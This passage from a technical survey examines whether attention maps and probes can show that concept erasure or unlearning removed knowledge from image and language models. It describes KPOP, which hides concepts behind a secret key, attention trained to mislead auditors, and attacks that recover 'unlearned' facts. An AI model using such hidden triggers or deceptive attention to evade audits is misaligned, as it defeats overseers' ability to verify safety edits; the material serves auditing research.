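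To check an edit that erased "horse", the auditor could make an equally large edit that erases "trumpet" from another copy of the original model, then see how much the attention map for "horse" changes. The auditor could measure the size of the edits by the change in the weights or by the change in pictures unrelated to either concept, and it's best to try both. With 19 unrelated edits for comparison, the horse edit would have a 1 in 20 chance of changing the horse map the most if it were no different from the others. UCE and RECE are fast enough to make 20 edits practical.

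Basavaraj and Kumar (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, ran a control of this kind on a language model, though they weren't studying erasure. Their edit removes the part of a head's output that points along the token's own value vector, and they tested whether that direction mattered. They trained a model with 51 million parameters from eight random seeds in three versions: without the edit, with it, and with a similar edit along an arbitrary direction. The real edit lowered the model's prediction loss by 0.0029 on average. The arbitrary one raised it by 0.0011, which is within the range of chance. A direct comparison also favoured the real edit (p = 0.0018), so the benefit did depend on the direction. Without the arbitrary edit, they couldn't have ruled out that removing any direction would help. However, the effect is tiny, and the two edits didn't necessarily remove equal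 amounts.

Their measurements on already trained models are more worrying for an auditor, because they show that a very repeatable statistic can still be a poor guide to what an edit will do. They recorded how closely each head's output aligned with the token's own value vector, then measured how much the model's loss changed when they removed the aligned part. Alignment was repeatable, with a correlation of at least 0.99 between two halves of the test text. But the rank correlation between a head's alignment and the effect of removal was only 0.46 in GPT-2, 0.15 in Pythia-160M and −0.03 in the larger Pythia-410M. Noise in the measured effects explains some of the weak correlation in the Pythia models, but probably not all of it.

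Much of the alignment wasn't specific to the token either. In nine models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, comparing the output with the value vector of a random earlier token gave 48 to 63 per cent as much alignment. An attention statistic needs a similar baseline, such as the share of attention an unrelated word receives at the same place in the prompt.

*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), a paper on reading concepts from a model's neurons, makes such checks a rule. An instrument has to pass two null tests before anyone interprets its readings. Seven further checks only describe its limits, and the whole set has to be repeated for every new model. An edited model is a new model, so under this rule DAAM's success on unedited Stable Diffusion wouldn't justify using it after an erasure.

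**A model known to keep the concept.** This is the most informative of the four controls because it tests for the most serious audit mistake, calling a suppressed concept removed. The other controls can show that a statistic responds to learning and that its change is specific to the edit, but an edit that only redirects the word "horse" would also change the horse map specifically.

### The hidden cassette player

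Bui and colleagues, whose scattered maps for "cassette player" seemed to show a successful erasure, nearly provide this last control. Their method, KPOP, hides a concept so that the developer can restore it with a secret key. The key is a set of learned vectors that the developer appends to the prompt's vectors in a cross-attention layer.

Write $\epsilon_\theta$ for the original model's noise prediction and $\epsilon_{\theta'}$ for the edited model's, $c$ for the concept's name, $c^*$ for a neutral prompt such as "a photo", and $k$ for the key. Training alternates between improving the key and changing the model to minimise

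$$\lVert\epsilon_{\theta'}(c)-\epsilon_\theta(c^*)\rVert^2+\lambda\,\lVert\epsilon_{\theta'}(c,k)-\epsilon_\theta(c)\rVert^2$$

The first term makes the name alone produce something neutral. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, makes the name and key together produce what the name alone used to produce.

Bui and colleagues hid five kinds of object at a time and generated 500 images of each. They repeated this with four different sets of five. The table shows the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the objects.

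| | Classifier's first guess | Among its first five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.0 | 97.6 |
| Edited model without the key | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| Edited model with the key | 71.5 | 95.3 |

The objects almost never appeared without the key, but with it they appeared nearly as often as before the edit. Without the key, the attention maps for "cassette player" were scattered, which a reader could easily mistake for a sign of removal. Bui and colleagues say that the model diverts attention away from the concept, which is a fair description of suppression, and they don't claim that the scattered maps show removal.

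"English springer", a dog breed that the edit did not hide, served as a comparison. In both the original and the edited model, seven of its eight attention maps covered the dog's body and the other covered the background. The scatter was therefore specific to the hidden concept, not a sign that the edit had broken attention for every word. So a model may still be able to draw a concept even when an edit has changed attention for that concept specifically.

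The maps and recovery rates don't match exactly, because the rates are averages over sets of objects, whereas the maps show a single example, "cassette player". That example is also awkward. When Pham and colleagues tested the same version of Stable Diffusion before any edit, a classifier's first guess was "cassette player" for only 6.4 per cent of the relevant images, by far the lowest figure of their ten objects. The high average for first guesses is therefore weak evidence about cassette players. The averages for the first five guesses are more reassuring, since the original model's 97.6 per cent would be unlikely if the classifier nearly always missed one of the objects.

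### Is the knowledge in the key?

A more serious objection is that the key may contain the knowledge. If so, the model itself might have lost the concept, and the scattered attention map would correctly indicate that loss. Bui and colleagues give this objection some support when they write that the key "captures knowledge of undesirable concepts" and reduces how much the concepts depend on the model's main weights. But elsewhere they say the knowledge "remains intact" within the edited model.

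The key is large enough to hold a lot of information. By default, it seems to be ten times as long as the prompt. The prompt has 77 tokens with 768 numbers each, so the key would contain about 590,000 numbers. People have taught Stable Diffusion new subjects by learning a single vector of 768 numbers.

But a vector that gets a model to draw something needn't hold the knowledge of what that thing looks like. The word "nudity" gets an unedited model to draw nudity, even though the word's vector doesn't hold all the knowledge of what bodies look like. In KPOP, training keeps the key close to the vector of the concept's name. When Bui and colleagues hid nudity, the key became most similar to the text "a nude person", which suggests that the key works much like an ordinary prompt.

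The place where the key enters supports the same conclusion. By default, the key goes into only one cross-attention layer, in the middle of the U-Net, where the image is an 8 × 8 grid. The rest of the network has to turn that coarse signal into a recognisable object. The second training term also directly rewards the edited weights for doing this, so the edited model has been trained to draw the hidden object.

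The knowledge is therefore probably shared between the model, which can draw the object, and the key, which triggers the drawing. Learning a key of the same size for a model whose training data contained no cassette players could test this. If that key worked just as well, it would have to contain most of what makes cassette players recognisable. If it failed, the difference would have to come from the edited model's weights. Pham and colleagues found that learned word vectors work much less well for concepts missing from the training data, but their vectors were far smaller than this key.

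KPOP could also be used to test attention statistics across different degrees of suppression. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 10 lowered the share of images without the hidden object from 96.8 to about 40 per cent, by the first-five measure. Training encourages all of these models to keep the concept accessible with the key. If the attention maps became steadily less scattered as $\lambda$ rose, while recovery with the key stayed about the same, scatter would track suppression rather than removal. Bui and colleagues report no maps for these models, and none made with the key.

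### When training targets attention directly

Attention is an even worse guide when developers train the model to change it. *Forget-Me-Not* does exactly that. It takes a reference picture of the concept, adds noise, and runs the U-Net with a prompt that names the concept. It then collects the cross-attention maps $A_t$ at that denoising step and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{a\in A_t}\lVert a^{[n]}\rVert^2$$

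where $a^{[n]}$ is the part of a map that belongs to the concept's own tokens. Training takes as few as 35 steps, or about 30 seconds.

This loss doesn't measure the generated picture, and within a given cross-attention layer it doesn't involve the value vectors. Training can change the value matrices of earlier layers, because those affect the queries of later ones, but only to the extent that this helps reduce attention. A model could therefore reach a low loss by moving attention from the concept's name to the start marker or the end-of-text tokens, without losing any of its ability to draw the concept.

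*Forget-Me-Not* defines forgetting as separating "concept prompts and visual contents", which concerns the link from word to concept. Yet it applies a stricter standard to the simpler method of deleting a word from the model's vocabulary. It says this "doesn't forget anything in actuality", because someone could recover the concept by searching for another vector that evokes it. By that standard, low attention to the word doesn't show that *Forget-Me-Not* removed the concept either. When Pham and colleagues ran such a search on models edited with *Forget-Me-Not*, the average recognition rate for ten erased objects rose from 3.9 to 44.6 per cent, although two of them, churches and English springers, did not return at all.

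The starting figure of 3.9 per cent also complicates the earlier comparison with ESD. *Forget-Me-Not* often failed to suppress the object in the benchmark that Mola and colleagues list, but Pham and colleagues suppressed most objects with it. The settings evidently matter a lot, so the benchmark's poor result may reflect poorly chosen settings rather than a limit of training on attention. The recovery result is better evidence about such a limit, because the method had already suppressed the objects.

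Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2020) had shown the same weakness in text classifiers, in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*. They trained classifiers with a penalty for attending to certain words, such as gendered words when predicting a person's occupation from a biography. The classifiers gave those words very little attention but still relied on them, and lost little accuracy. In a human study, the altered attention maps misled people into thinking that a biased classifier did not use gender. A network can keep using a word it barely attends to by passing the information through other positions, or by making the word's vector longer so that a small attention weight still makes a large contribution.

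The clearest example is an erasure method for FLUX. *Concept Erasure via Attention Redirection* (Schechter, Gal and colleagues, 2026) freezes all the model's weights and adds one artificial "eraser" token to the prompt. Training adjusts only the token's keys and a scaling factor, so that the eraser takes the attention that would have gone to the concept's name. During generation, the eraser supplies the value vectors of a neutral word, such as "person" for "Spiderman". The maps show attention moving from the name to the eraser, but the model has lost nothing, since removing the token restores the original exactly.

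The training set-up provides a second test. During training, the eraser carries the concept's own value vectors instead of the neutral ones, and one term of the loss rewards the model for still reconstructing pictures of the concept. To the extent that training succeeds, the model draws Spiderman while giving the word "Spiderman" almost no attention. This is like the edit in the earlier worked example that moves attention to the end-of-text token, except that here the attention moves to the eraser. *Concept Erasure via Attention Redirection* only shows pictures made with the neutral values, but it would be easy to restore the concept's values and see how much of the concept returns.

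### The controls that are missing

The adapter from Mola and colleagues, the eraser token and KPOP all change attention while the concept stays available. An auditor who took the changed attention maps as proof of removal would be wrong about the first two, which leave the original weights frozen, and probably wrong about KPOP.

These cases don't tell us how often attention would mislead an auditor in practice. All three methods are designed to be reversible, while developers at least intend most safety edits to be permanent. Estimating an error rate would require many edited models, some known to keep the concept and others known to lack it.

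The attention studies discussed so far appear to lack the second group. Mola and colleagues, Saha and colleagues, and Bui and colleagues also don't seem to report maps from a model with random weights, or maps of the erased word after an equally large edit to something else. The English springer result comes closest. It shows that attention to a dog stayed intact after an edit that hid cassette players, but it doesn't show whether hiding a dog would have left attention to cassette players intact.

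Most of the missing tests would be easy to run. A model with random weights needs no training, and a researcher could make a set of unrelated UCE edits in an afternoon. Training a model that never learned the concept would take more work, but a small one would do for a first test. Until someone runs that test, nobody knows whether attention to an absent concept would look compact, scattered or faint, so there is no reference pattern for judging an edited model's attention map.

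## What do self-attention patterns show in edited language models?

Attention is easier to compare before and after an edit in a language model than in an image model. The original and edited language models can process the same text, so differences between their attention maps aren't partly caused by a different picture, as they can be in an image model. But interpreting those differences requires knowing what attention does when a model recalls a fact.

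### How a language model recalls a fact

Take the sentence "Evelyn Desmet was born in". Desmet is an invented author from TOFU, a benchmark for unlearning, and her birthplace is Brussels. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how two models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, complete sentences of this kind. On their account, a model that knows the answer works roughly like this:

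1. In the early layers, feed-forward layers (the parts of the network that process each position separately) add facts about the person to the vector at the end of the name. The vector at "Desmet" then holds many facts about her, not only the one the sentence asks for.
2. Attention brings information about what the sentence asks, "born in", to the last position.
3. In later layers, attention heads at the last position read the vector at "Desmet" and carry the birthplace across.

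Geva and colleagues tested this by blocking attention between chosen positions in a range of layers and measuring the probability of the right answer, rather than inferring it from attention weights. The probability fell sharply when they blocked the last position from attending to the name in the later layers. Both models are small and old, so the details may differ in current ones.

If the account is right, an edit can stop the answer in several places.

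| What the edit changes | Attention from the last position to "Desmet" | Is Brussels still in the vector at "Desmet"? |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layers no longer add the birthplace | May stay the same | No |
| Heads no longer attend to the name | Falls | Yes |
| Heads attend to the name, but their value vectors omit the birthplace | May stay the same | Yes |
| Later layers suppress the answer after it arrives | May stay the same | Yes |

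Only one change in the table directly lowers attention to the name, and it leaves the stored birthplace intact. The table is a simplification, because keys and queries depend on the vectors, so an edit to the feed-forward layers could also shift attention as a side effect. Still, a fall in attention is better evidence that an edit blocked the route to a fact than that it removed the fact.

If an edit to the attention layers stops a model from giving an answer, it doesn't follow that those layers held the fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested a version of this inference from where an edit works to where a fact is stored. They located facts by causal tracing, which scrambles the subject's name and then restores the original activations in one place at a time to see where that brings the answer back. They then edited the same facts at different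 layers. The choice of layer predicted the edit's success well, but the tracing result for the particular fact added almost nothing to the prediction. This was also true when the aim was to erase a fact rather than replace it.

### Training attention away from the fact

Tests of edits that deliberately block the route come closest to showing what low self-attention means. Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say*, introduced a method of this kind called Attention Shifting. It scores each token of a text by how much more uncertain the model becomes when the token is masked, and marks the tokens with high scores as carrying the fact. With $m_j=1$ for a marked token and 0 for any other, the method calculates a target for each attention weight:

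$$\hat M_{ij}=\frac{M_{ij}\,(1-\lambda m_j)}{\sum_k M_{ik}\,(1-\lambda m_k)}$$

With $\lambda=0.9$, for example, a single marked token that had a weight of 0.4 gets a target of about 0.06, and the rest goes to the unmarked tokens. Training then minimises

$$\alpha\sum_{\text{forget}}\text{KL}(M\,\Vert\,\hat M)+(1-\alpha)\sum_{\text{retain}}\text{KL}(M^{+}\,\Vert\,M)$$

The sums run over all layers and heads, and $M^{+}$ is a target that slightly raises attention to the important words in texts the model should still know. Only small adapters in the attention modules change, about 12 million parameters in total.

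Tan and colleagues took a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters that had learned about the invented authors in the TOFU dataset, and trained it to forget five of them. On the texts to forget, the loss had a term for attention but none for the answer. After the edit, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones was only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the correct tokens were outside its five most likely predictions 97 per cent of the time. When asked where Evelyn Desmet was born, the edited model answered "Nobody knows." Accuracy on questions about other invented authors rose by 6 points, and accuracy on general knowledge fell by 3. These results are good evidence that changing attention can suppress a fact.

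It's much weaker evidence of removal. TOFU also measures how closely an edited model resembles one trained without the forgotten authors. Attention Shifting scored 0.17, the second lowest of the 11 methods compared, and the highest score was 0.89. The score is the p-value of a statistical test, so 0.17 doesn't prove that the two models differ. But Tan and colleagues accept that their model behaves differently. They argue that refusing to answer is safer, because a model that never learned about an author may invent an answer. Refusal is a sensible aim for privacy, but it doesn't make the model equivalent to one that never learned the fact.

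They tested recovery only through the prompt, by rewording the questions, perturbing them and adding noise. The overlap with the correct answer rose from 0.02 to between 0.07 and 0.11, and the correct tokens stayed outside the top 50 predictions at least 92 per cent of the time. They conclude that the edit suppressed the underlying memory pathways rather than just masking them. In their limitations section, they more cautiously describe the method as "behavioural suppression rather than complete representational erasure" and warn that probing might expose traces of the knowledge and that retraining could bring it back. The experiments support this second description better, because an edit that only blocked access to the knowledge would also withstand rewording.

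Attention Shifting did much worse when another group tried it. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested it with real-world facts and the Harry Potter books on three newer models. They measured forgetting as the percentage fall in accuracy from the original model. On direct questions, accuracy fell by 5.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, 56.5 per cent for Qwen3-14B and 16.1 per cent for Qwen3-32B.

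They also asked about the facts indirectly, for example which continent a person's country of citizenship is in, without naming the country. On two of the six kinds of indirect question, the edited Llama model was 44 and 55 per cent more accurate than before the edit, but on two others its accuracy fell by more than 70 per cent. Poor settings may explain part of these erratic results. Facts that appear many times in a model's training data are also probably harder to block than facts about a few invented authors it was recently trained on. Qian and colleagues also ran recovery attacks on the methods and conclude that unlearned knowledge remains "highly vulnerable" to them.

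### Learning from a model with flattened attention

Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*, also start from attention, but their training target is different. They make a copy of the model, the teacher, and divide its attention scores by a temperature $\tau$ before the softmax:

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\tau\sqrt d}\right)V$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the weights. Suppose one token has a weight of 0.90 and ten others have 0.01 each. At $\tau=2.3$, the value used for TOFU, the large weight falls to about 0.41. Flattening made the teacher much worse at predicting words that carry facts, while its predictions of words like "is" and "the" suffered less. The edited model then learns to match the teacher's predictions on the texts to forget. Write $p_\tau$ for the teacher's distribution over the next token and $p$ for the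 edited model's:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{forget}}=\text{KL}(p_\tau\,\Vert\,p)$$

Another term preserves its behaviour on other texts.

This loss trains the edited model to produce the same predictions as a teacher model with flat attention, but despite the method's name, it doesn't require the edited model's own attention to be flat. The version for hazardous knowledge trains the edited model to match the teacher's activations at layer 7, and updates only the feed-forward weights in layers 5 to 7. The matrices that produce queries and keys don't change, so attention can shift only because their inputs have changed. Zare Zade and colleagues report no attention statistics for the edited models, so the attention maps might be flat or might look much like the original model's.

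The method suppresses facts well. On TOFU, a combined measure of forgetting rose from about 3 per cent to between 78 and 83 per cent, with little loss elsewhere. In one model, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology fell from 64.3 to 32.1 per cent, while a general knowledge score fell only from 58.5 to 57.5.

Tests on news articles and the Harry Potter books allow a stricter comparison because they include a model trained without the texts that the edited model should forget. The table shows results for one of the method's two variants. The leakage score is based on how well an outsider can tell the training texts from unseen ones, and a score of 0 means the edited model gives the same result as the model trained without the texts to be forgotten.

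| | Original model | Edited model | Trained without the texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| News: reciting passages | 57.9 | 8.8 | 20.2 |
| News: answering questions | 64.4 | 46.8 | 32.8 |
| News: leakage | −99.8 | 59.6 | 0 |
| Books: reciting passages | 99.7 | 5.3 | 14.4 |
| Books: answering questions | 47.1 | 28.6 | 30.3 |
| Books: leakage | −57.3 | −51.0 | 0 |

After the edit, the model recited less of the news articles than a comparison model that had never trained on them, but it answered more questions about them. For the books, its answers were close to the comparison model's, but the edit barely changed the leakage score. The edited model therefore doesn't match one that never learned the texts. Zare Zade and colleagues ran no recovery test, so it's unknown how much of the suppressed knowledge would return.

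Flattening attention one layer at a time hurt predictions of factual words most in layers 3 to 8. A teacher model with attention flattened only in layers 6 to 8 worked almost as well as one with attention flattened everywhere. The paper takes this as support for the view that early layers store most facts.

This is somewhat surprising if the heads that carry the answer to the last position are in later layers. One possible explanation is that attention in early layers joins the parts of a name, so that the vector at "Desmet" also contains "Evelyn" and the feed-forward layers can recognise the person. Flattening would then disrupt recall before any head carried the answer to the last position. If so, an auditor who measured only the attention from the last position to the name would miss this disruption. Zare Zade and colleagues didn't train a model with a teacher flattened only in later layers,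 so their results don't show that the early layers are the best place for this edit.

They also offer a proof that some temperature removes facts while keeping language fluent, but the proof assumes that facts disappear at a lower temperature than fluency does. The case for the method therefore depends on the experiments.

### Unchanged attention and changed answers

*SIEVE* does the opposite of Attention Shifting. It leaves the attention weights out of its loss and suppresses the value vectors, much as value-space erasure does in image models. The task is to make a vision-language model forget some facts about a pictured person, such as their occupation or date of birth, but keep others, such as their hobbies. With $V^{(\ell)}$ for the value vectors in layer $\ell$ of $H$ layers, and $\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}$ for the ordinary prediction loss, the loss for questions to forget is

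$$-\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}+\frac1H\sum_{\ell}\lVert V^{(\ell)}\rVert^2$$

The minus sign makes the correct answer less likely, and the other term pushes the values towards zero. For questions to keep, the loss has the ordinary sign, and a similar term holds the values close to those of the original model, $\bar V^{(\ell)}$:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}+\frac1H\sum_{\ell}\lVert V^{(\ell)}-\bar V^{(\ell)}\rVert^2$$

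The table shows the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model, on multiple-choice questions about pictures. One variant in the table suppresses the keys instead of the values, which changes the attention weights directly.

| | Questions to forget | Same facts, reworded questions and altered faces | Questions to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.7 | 50.2 | 43.8 |
| Values suppressed | 20.1 | 44.4 | 39.2 |
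| Keys suppressed | 21.1 | 49.3 | 34.3 |

Scores on the questions the model should forget are almost the same whether the edit targets keys or values, so they cannot be used to tell whether the edit changed the attention weights directly or only what the tokens contribute.

When multiple-choice questions were reworded and shown with a slightly different face, suppressing the values lowered LLaVA's accuracy by only 5.7 points, hardly more than the 4.6-point drop on questions the model was meant to keep. Most of the forgetting didn't carry over to the altered questions. It carried over better in other tests, where accuracy on altered questions fell from 21.3 to 9.7 per cent for fill-in-the-blank and, in another model, Qwen2-VL, from 45.6 to 28.0 per cent for multiple-choice. But for LLaVA, the multiple-choice results alone would be enough to reject a claim of removal.

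*SIEVE* claims that the edit stayed local, based on attention maps from the last two layers. These maps look very similar before and after the edit, with only minor changes in intensity. This comparison has several weaknesses.

This evidence relies on visual inspection of attention maps, with no statistic and no baseline for how much an unrelated edit would change them. In language models, the first token often acts as an attention sink and takes most of the weight. On a colour scale that extends to 0.8, a fall from 0.02 to 0.005 on the token that matters is barely visible. The maps also cover only two of the model's 32 layers. The heads that carry the answer could be in any of the others, and by the last two layers the answer may already have reached the last token position.

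Even a perfect measurement of attention would have limited value here, because the edit trains only the matrices that produce the value vectors and so can change attention only indirectly. The attention maps should therefore look similar before and after the edit, whether or not the model forgot anything. Without the term that pushes the values towards zero, the edited model still answered 57.4 per cent of the questions it was meant to forget, compared with 20.1 per cent for the full method. If that version also trained only the value matrices, its attention maps would probably have changed just as little.

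*SIEVE* argues that suppressing values is safer than suppressing keys. Editing the keys leaves the content in place, so an attacker who can set the attention weights by hand could make the heads read it again. The paper illustrates such an attack with a case study but gives no recovery rate and leaves stronger recovery tests to future work. A larger version of this experiment would be valuable because it directly tests whether the content survived a change in attention.

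### Focus without attention weights

Some evidence that seems to be about attention in unlearned language models comes from a different measurement. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, introduced unPact, which measures how much a model's answer depends on each word of the prompt. It deletes a token $x_i$ from the prompt $x$ and records the change in the average log probability of the answer $y$:

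$$C(x_i,y)=\text{LP}(x,y)-\text{LP}(x\setminus x_i,\,y)$$

Zhang and colleagues call the tokens that contribute most the key words. If the key words before and after unlearning overlap enough, they say that the model has kept its focus. They measure contribution by leaving out one token at a time, and they don't examine attention weights. In the recurrent text classifiers studied in the debate over attention as explanation, this leave-one-out measure agreed only weakly with attention. Their results therefore don't show whether attention to the key words fell.

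Six unlearning methods were tested on three language models. The table gives the percentage of questions on which self-attention kept its focus after editing, averaged over the methods.

| | Still answered correctly | No longer answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 69.6 | 35.4 |
| Harry Potter books | 49.6 | 28.2 |
| Hazardous biology | 24.3 | 18.0 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that unlearning works by disrupting the model's focus on key words. The news results fit this, but the way the team measured focus may account for part of the difference. They define key words as those that support whatever answer the model gives. Asked about a pay rise for nurses in Scotland, one model answered 6.5 per cent before unlearning and 7 per cent afterwards. Different words may well support a different answer, so the loss of focus could be a result of the wrong answer rather than its cause.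 Measuring how much each word contributes to the correct answer, both before and after unlearning, would avoid this problem. In the hazardous biology tests, the models had lost focus on about three quarters of the questions they still answered correctly, so losing focus does not always lead to a wrong answer.

The recovery test is more convincing. Zhang and colleagues took questions that the original model had answered correctly and the edited model got wrong, so the edited model's starting score was zero. They then added an instruction to focus on some of the original key words, such as "Northern". They didn't change the weights, and the model always chose its most likely next token. On the news questions, this recovered 51.2 per cent of the forgotten answers. Another recovery method, sampling many answers from the edited model without emphasising anything, recovered 33.8 per cent. For the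 books, the figures were 30.7 and 15.3 per cent.

An answer such as "100 gigabytes" is hard to guess, so much of the knowledge must still have been in the edited models. The exact recovery rates are less certain, because the test tries many subsets of the key words and seems to count an answer as recovered if any subset works. The hazardous biology questions are multiple choice, so a model that merely changed its answer between attempts would often be right by luck, which makes the 54.4 per cent recovery rate on them hard to interpret. Emphasising irrelevant words, or running the same procedure on a model that never saw the articles, would show how much of the effect is specific to the key words and the knowledge.

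The emphasis may have worked by drawing attention back to the key words. Repeating a word gives later positions another copy to attend to, and the instruction might also change how the model processes the first copy. But the emphasis could equally have worked by changing how the feed-forward layers processed the question. Recording the attention weights with and without the instruction would be an easy way to check.

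### What one can infer from the pattern

Suppose an auditor runs the same text through a model before and after an edit, and finds that the last position gives much less attention to a person's name after the edit. If an equally large edit to another fact doesn't have this effect, the auditor can conclude that the edit changed how information moves from the name to the answer. That might explain why the model no longer answers. But it is weak evidence of what the vector at the name contains, because the model adds facts to that vector before the attention heads read it. Running the edited model with the original model's attention weights could show whether the fact is still there.

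A fall in attention to the whole prompt may also mean that the edit damaged the model. Zhang and colleagues found that when unlearning went too far, the output became nonsense and no longer depended on any word of the prompt. An auditor should therefore also measure attention on unrelated questions.

If a numerical statistic shows no change in attention at any layer or head, the edit probably doesn't work mainly by redirecting attention. But this doesn't make removal more likely. The feed-forward layers may have stopped supplying the fact, the value vectors may no longer pass it on, or a later layer may suppress it just before the output. The edit may also have failed, and a few wrong answers given by chance may have made it look successful. Attention could look the same in all of these cases, so an auditor has to examine the vectors themselves, for instance with a probe, to tell them apart.

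## Are trained probes better evidence than attention?

Unlike an attention statistic, a probe tests what information the activations hold. A probe might find a birthplace in the vector at "Desmet" even if no later layer uses it. But probes also have faults, some of which make an edited model appear to retain more information than it does.

### How a linear probe works

The basic idea is simple, as Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, puts it: train a classifier to predict some property from a model's activations. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an edited model still distinguishes the authors it should have forgotten from other authors. The auditor runs texts about both groups through the model and saves a vector $x$ for each text from a chosen layer. The probe then learns weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

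$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

is high for forgotten authors and low for the others. The probe is linear because it uses only a weighted sum of the numbers in $x$. The model's own weights don't change. Finally, the auditor tests the probe on texts that it didn't see in training.

When two classes are equally common, guessing gives an accuracy of 50 per cent. Many studies instead report the AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen forgotten text above a randomly chosen other text. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

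Accuracy also sets a minimum on how much information the activations hold. If the probe is wrong on a share $e$ of new texts from two balanced classes, the activations must contain at least

$$1+e\log_2 e+(1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

bits of information about the class. An error rate of 10 per cent implies at least 0.53 bits out of a possible 1. An error rate of 50 per cent implies at least zero bits, which rules nothing out, because a different probe might do better.

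### What probes found in unlearned models

In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) trained linear probes on every layer of language models edited with five unlearning methods. The probes could still tell the forgotten data from other data, even where standard output tests suggested that the edit had worked. The paper plots the AUROC scores by layer but doesn't list them. It does give numbers for a second analysis, which compares the original and edited models.

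Let $Y$ record whether a text belongs to the forgotten data, and let $B$ and $U$ be the activations of the original and the edited model. The information about $Y$ in the original model splits into two parts:

$$I(Y;B)=I_{\text{unlearned}}+I_{\text{residual}}$$

The unlearned part is information only the original model holds, and the residual part is information both models hold. To estimate the residual part, Goel and colleagues train one probe on each model's final layer and penalise the two probes for disagreeing. The better these probes predict $Y$, the more residual information there is.

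The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU. Forget quality is TOFU's own test, which compares the model's outputs with those of a model trained without the forgotten authors.

| Method | Forget quality | Unlearned (bits) | Residual (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
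| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Trained without the authors | 1.00 | – | 0.002 |

The first four methods train the model to make the forgotten answers less likely, and RMU scrambles the activations that the forgotten texts produce. SimNPO and RMU score almost the same on the output test, but SimNPO leaves nearly twice as much residual information.

The sizes of these estimates are doubtful. Every method started from the same original model, so by the equation above, each row should have the same total. But the totals range from 0.63 bits for gradient ascent to 0.89 bits for RMU. The order of the methods is more believable, since it was the same in all three model families.

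Goel and colleagues also tested whether residual information predicts how easily an attacker can undo the edit, which none of the attention studies did. One attack briefly retrains the model on harmless text. The other removes a direction in the activations that is linked to refusing. Across the three model families, residual information correlated with the success of retraining at 0.60 to 0.71 and with the success of removing the direction at 0.45 to 0.56. A membership test based only on the model's outputs had lower correlations in all six comparisons, at 0.39 to 0.51 for retraining and 0.24 to 0.44 for removing the direction. This is good evidence that probes add information to output tests. But even a correlation of 0.71 leaves about half of the variation unexplained, and the paper in one place describes the same figures as regression coefficients, which would be harder to interpret.

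More basically, these probes detect whether a text belongs to the forgotten data, not whether the model still stores the facts in it. Suppose an edited model detects the name "Evelyn Desmet" and refuses to answer. A probe could then identify questions about her even if the model no longer stored her birthplace. The residual part would include this signal, because it counts anything that lets both models predict $Y$. Comparison with the model trained without the authors doesn't rule this out, since that model was never edited. An auditor could apply the edit to that model and run the probe again. If the probe then succeeded, it would be detecting an effect of the edit rather than facts that survived it.

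### When the probe learns the task itself

A probe is a trained model, so it can learn things that aren't in the activations. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studies probes that label each word's part of speech. Such a probe might find the part of speech in the activations, or it might only identify the word and memorise its label.

Hewitt and Liang measured memorisation by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The language model can't have encoded these labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorising them. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. They tested several probes on ELMo, an early language model.

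| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes label parts of speech almost perfectly, but the one with 1,000 hidden units does nearly as well on random labels. Its high accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's.

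Selectivity, the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on a control task, depends on the model's activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control-task accuracy dropped substantially when the probe used a model with random weights. An edit that scrambles activations could also make words harder to identify and lower control-task accuracy, even with the same probe. An auditor should therefore report both accuracies before and after the edit, not just the difference between them.

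More powerful probes carry a greater risk of memorisation. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, used probes that generate whole answers. For each layer, they trained a copy of the edited model's output layer on 80 per cent of the questions and answers that the model should have forgotten, then tested it on the other 20 per cent. In one example, three edited models gave the wrong year for a stag party that Paul O'Grady hosted for Elton John and David Furnish, but the layer 28 probes for all three gave the right year, 2005.

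This may not show hidden knowledge, because a model that never saw the news article might also have got it right. The couple's civil partnership in December 2005 was widely reported. TOFU's 400 questions concern only 20 authors, so splitting them by question would put the same authors in the training and test sets, and the probe could learn something about them during its own training. Running the same probe on a model trained without the forgotten texts would show how much of the probe's success comes from the edited model.

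### Information that the model doesn't use

Activations can also hold information that has no effect on the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this on BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions it used from the activations, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always choosing the most common label. Then they ran the rest of the model and measured how well it predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

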